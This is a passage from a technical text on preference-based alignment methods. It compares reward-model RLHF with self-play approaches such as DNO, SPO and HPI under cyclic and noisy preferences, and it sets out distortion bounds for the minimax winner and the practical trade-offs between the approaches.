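Every policy then beats or ties all its predecessors, and we can keep the last one.

The equation fails when preferences are cyclic. In the earlier run of Hedge on the three-option matrix, with a learning rate of 1, each policy from round 6 to round 20 beats the one before it, and the 15 margins sum to $0.77$. But the policy of round 20 loses to the policy of round 5 by $0.27$, winning 36% of comparisons. Only the average policy has a guarantee against every opponent.

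Rosset and colleagues nevertheless describe their algorithm, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), as improving monotonically. DNO fits each Hedge update to a large batch of comparisons. The description is correct when each policy is compared with its predecessor, but not for the sequence as a whole. In their main test, a seven-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7% to 33%. A win rate against one fixed opponent is an ordinary reward, so this result can't show whether the later models still beat the earlier ones.

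Approximation error can also make the new policy lose after a single step. In the first round of the three-option run, the new policy wins by only $0.027$, and moving seven percentage points of probability from $b$ to $a$ would make it lose. Rosset and colleagues proved that the squared error of DNO's fit shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons if the network can represent the exact update and the sampled replies cover the relevant cases. With enough data, the new policy should therefore keep most of its winning margin.

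### The reward that best fits a cycle

A reward model fitted to cyclic preferences still ranks the options, and policy iteration will maximise the fitted reward. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that option $i$ beats option $j$ with probability $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

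Suppose the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair in the three-option matrix. Adding up the win probabilities gives $0.7$ for $a$, $1.3$ for $b$ and $1$ for $c$. The rewards that reproduce these totals are about $-0.417$ for $a$, $0.417$ for $b$ and $0$ for $c$, up to a constant:

| Comparison | Oracle | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ beats $b$ | 70% | 30% |
| $b$ beats $c$ | 100% | 60% |
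| $c$ beats $a$ | 100% | 60% |

The fit gives $b$ a higher reward than $a$, although the direct comparisons between them favor $a$. The wins of $b$ over $c$ raise the reward of $b$, and the losses of $a$ to $c$ lower the reward of $a$. Together, these effects outweigh the direct comparisons.

RLHF usually maximises the fitted reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\alpha$. With a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so it always plays $c$ more often than $a$. The minimax winner plays $a$ two and a half times as often as $c$, so no value of $\alpha$ can produce it. The best value, $\alpha \approx 0.27$, gives an optimality gap of $0.153$, compared with $0.200$ for the uniform policy. As the penalty vanishes, the policy approaches pure $b$, which has a gap of $0.4$.

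Swamy and colleagues use this matrix to prove that reward-based methods can miss the minimax winner, but they simplify the fit. They set the reward to $1$ for $b$ and $0$ for $a$ and $c$, and conclude that the penalised policy must play $a$ and $c$ equally often. The actual fit gives $a$ and $c$ different rewards, in the opposite order to their probabilities under the minimax winner, so the penalised policy still misses the winner. They also show that the minimax winner has a higher DPO loss than the uniform policy at every setting of DPO's scale parameter, so DPO cannot return it either.

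A small first step on the fitted reward agrees with Hedge, whose payoffs under the uniform policy ($-0.2$, $+0.2$ and $0$) are proportional to the fitted rewards. The methods differ once the policy moves, because Hedge recomputes the payoffs. As $b$ becomes more common, the payoff of $a$ rises, while its fitted reward stays the same. Swamy and colleagues suggest that refitting the reward to comparisons from the current policy may find the minimax winner on average if done often enough. In their tests, however, this method usually settled on one option.

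### When chance separates the two targets

The tray robot ran because running won 80% of comparisons, although walking earned more on average. The same can happen with a Bradley-Terry rater. Suppose one action always earns $5$, and another is a gamble that earns $50$ with probability $0.4$ and nothing otherwise. The gamble earns $20$ on average. The rater compares the outcomes, and prefers the sure $5$ with probability

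$$0.4\,\sigma(5-50) + 0.6\,\sigma(5-0) \approx 0.4\cdot 0 + 0.6\cdot 0.993 \approx 0.60.$$

The minimax winner therefore always takes the $5$, while policy iteration on the true reward takes the gamble.

The disagreement arises because the logistic curve is already nearly flat at a difference of 5, so a win by $45$ counts for hardly more than a win by $5$. If the rater were less decisive, with every reward difference divided by ten before entering the curve, the gamble would win 62% of comparisons. The curve is almost straight for small differences, so averaging win probabilities is almost the same as averaging rewards.

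Swamy and colleagues claim that the two targets coincide. This is true if each deterministic policy has a single fixed outcome, because the policy with the best outcome then wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. It is also true if the margins are differences in reward, even when outcomes are random.

Colaço Carr and colleagues use this second condition to restore agreement when the data come from a Bradley-Terry rater. Instead of taking the win probability minus one half as the margin, they propose learning a margin $M$ for which

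$$P(z \succ z') = \sigma\big(M(z,z')\big).$$

Under ideal conditions the learned margin is $r(z)-r(z')$. The gamble's average margin against the sure $5$ is then $0.4\cdot 45 + 0.6\cdot(-5) = 15$, which is the difference between the average rewards of $20$ and $5$. The minimax winner now takes the gamble. If the penalised game uses these margins, its solution is also the same as RLHF's, and is proportional to the reference policy times $e^{r/\alpha}$.

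Learning such a margin requires information about very rare answers. Suppose a fit has found rewards of $0$ and $5$ for the two smaller outcomes. The gamble looks better than the sure $5$ only if the fitted reward for the largest outcome exceeds $12.5$, since $0.4\cdot 12.5 = 5$. At that threshold, the odds that a rater prefers the $50$ to the $5$ are $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800 to 1. A few hundred comparisons in which raters always prefer the $50$ would not establish odds that high. A Bradley-Terry reward model has the same difficulty, so in practice a reward fitted to these comparisons might not favour the gamble either.

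### Whether the minimax winner is a good target

Differences between people can have the same effect as chance and are harder to correct. Suppose everyone gets $5$ from option $s$, while 40% of people get $50$ from option $g$ and the rest get nothing from it. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, 60% of the pooled comparisons again favour $s$. The minimax winner therefore chooses $s$, although $g$ gives four times as much on average.

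Taking the logarithm of the odds no longer helps. With the gamble, the rater sees whether the outcome was $50$ or $0$, so a model can learn a separate reward for each outcome, but here the data do not show who got $50$ from $g$ and who got nothing. A single reward fitted to the pooled comparisons also ranks $s$ first, so switching from self-play to policy iteration would not fix the problem.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how large this loss can be. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each reply, and prefers one reply to another with probability $\sigma(\beta \cdot \text{difference in utility})$. A larger $\beta$ means more decisive answers. A method's distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over populations. Dividing the example's utilities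 by $50$ puts them on this scale, with $\beta = 50$ and a ratio of $4$.

They proved that the minimax winner has a distortion of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

For $\beta=5$ the distortion is $2.53$, so the winner achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility. No method can guarantee more if each person contributes only one comparison. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the distortion approaches 1, because the logistic curve becomes a straight line.

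The upper bound follows from comparing the curve with straight lines. Let $v$ be one person's utility for a reply from the minimax winner, $v^*$ the same person's utility for a reply from the policy with the best average utility, and $k=\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12$. For utilities between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(v-v^*)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{4}\,v - k\,v^*.$$

If we average both sides over people and replies, the left-hand side is at least zero because the minimax winner does not lose to any policy. The best average utility is therefore at most $\beta/(4k)$ times the winner's, which is the formula above. The argument also covers policies close to the minimax winner. For $\beta = 5$, an optimality gap of $0.1$ lowers the guaranteed utility by $0.04$.

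A limit on how far policies may move from a reference model does not weaken the guarantee, provided that the winner at least ties with every policy inside the limit. RLHF has no comparable protection, because the policy with the highest fitted reward can lose to another available policy. Gölz and colleagues compared the two methods with exact optimisation and unlimited data:

| Setting | Distortion of the minimax winner | Distortion of RLHF |
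|---|---|---|
| No limit on moving from the reference | about $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$ | at least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ |
| KL limit, replies to compare drawn independently | about $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$ | can grow exponentially in $\beta$ |
| KL limit, replies to compare drawn as correlated pairs | about $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$ | no bound in terms of $\beta$ |

These results favour the minimax winner as a target when people in a population disagree. They concern worst cases, so they do not show that RLHF does worse on every population. The three-round training runs on language models may also end far from the minimax winner.

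Average utility is also not the only reasonable aim. In the example, $g$ has the higher average but leaves 60% of people with nothing, while $s$ gives everyone something. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion for groups within the population.

Another argument for the minimax winner is that it is stable when data are merged. If a policy is a minimax winner for each of two populations, it is also one for the combined population, because each combined margin is a weighted average of the two original margins. Swamy and colleagues point out that this matters when developers reuse preference datasets. A shared Borda winner also remains the winner after merging if every option faces the same mix of opponents, but duplicating an option can change the Borda winner, as it did in the three-option matrix.

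Swamy and colleagues also argue that a reward model can reduce diversity. If raters are evenly split between two options, a small error in the fitted reward can make the policy choose one option almost every time. But a small error in the margin has the same effect on the minimax winner, which always plays the favoured option if the estimated margin is $+0.01$ instead of zero. With only two options, the minimax winner needs to randomise only when they tie exactly. Its advantage in diversity comes from cycles among three or more options, and it doesn't give minorities a share in proportion to their size.

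### What a reward model saves

The strongest practical reason to fit a reward is that it combines information across comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model for 100 options has 99 free parameters, while a complete table of margins has 4,950 entries. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons therefore provides about 100 per reward parameter but only two per margin. If a reward explains the preferences, the simpler model can average out much more noise, as it may have done in the control tests with flipped answers.

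If the oracle randomly reverses each answer with probability $\varepsilon$, every margin shrinks by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. This does not change the minimax winner, which is the target of self-play, but finding it takes more comparisons. A learned preference model can also average out noise by sharing information between similar pairs, without requiring a single ranking of all outcomes. In the Car Dealer test, MTPO did well with such a model even though a reward had generated the comparisons.

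A reward model can also score each sample on its own, whereas self-play needs at least two samples for the same prompt, which Swamy and colleagues list as a limitation for language models. GRPO already draws a group of replies to each prompt, so the only extra work there is comparing pairs instead of scoring each reply once.

Another advantage of a fixed reward in long tasks is that the labels on old data do not change. In self-play, the payoff of a stored trajectory changes whenever the opponent changes, so the algorithm must compare the trajectory again or use an outdated payoff. A reward model can also evaluate single steps, as HPI's oracle does but SPO's does not.

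The table compares exact policy iteration with the exact versions of SPO and HPI, except in the row on queries during neural-network training. The bounds use different units of performance, so they show how the gap shrinks with the number of rounds $T$ rather than which number is smaller:

| | Policy iteration on a reward | SPO | HPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new policy | at least as good as all earlier ones | beats or ties its predecessor | beats or ties its predecessor |
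| Bound on the gap | $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$ | $4H\sqrt{\log n/T}$ | $4M_{\max}\tau\sqrt{\log n/T}$ |
| Policy covered by the bound | last iterate | average policy | policy built from the average occupancy measure |
| Kind of solution | some deterministic policy is optimal | may need to randomise and use the history | may need to randomise, but the present state is enough |
| Storage for the average | none needed | one total per history and action | one total per state and action |
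| Numbers that define the task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps | 40 rewards | more than $10^{31}$ margins | 780 margins |
| Queries per update in neural-network training | one score per step | usually 10 to 100 comparisons per new trajectory | about 410,000 comparisons per 2,048 steps |

The 780 margins for HPI are the distinct pairs among the 40 state-action pairs.

Some of these differences disappear when the margins are differences in reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that the contest then has the same optimal policies as the ordinary decision process, so a deterministic policy is enough. HPI becomes soft policy iteration on the reward, for the same reason that HPI-Clip becomes PPO. Its policies never get worse, and a user can keep the last one without storing an average.

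Rosset and colleagues call it unrealistic to deploy a uniform mixture of all the iterates when preferences are general. Like the practical version of SPO, DNO returns the iterate that does best on validation data. When preferences are cyclic, that iterate can be a poor substitute for the mixture. On the three-option matrix, for example, every pure option has a gap of at least $0.4$, while an equal mixture of the three has a gap of $0.2$.
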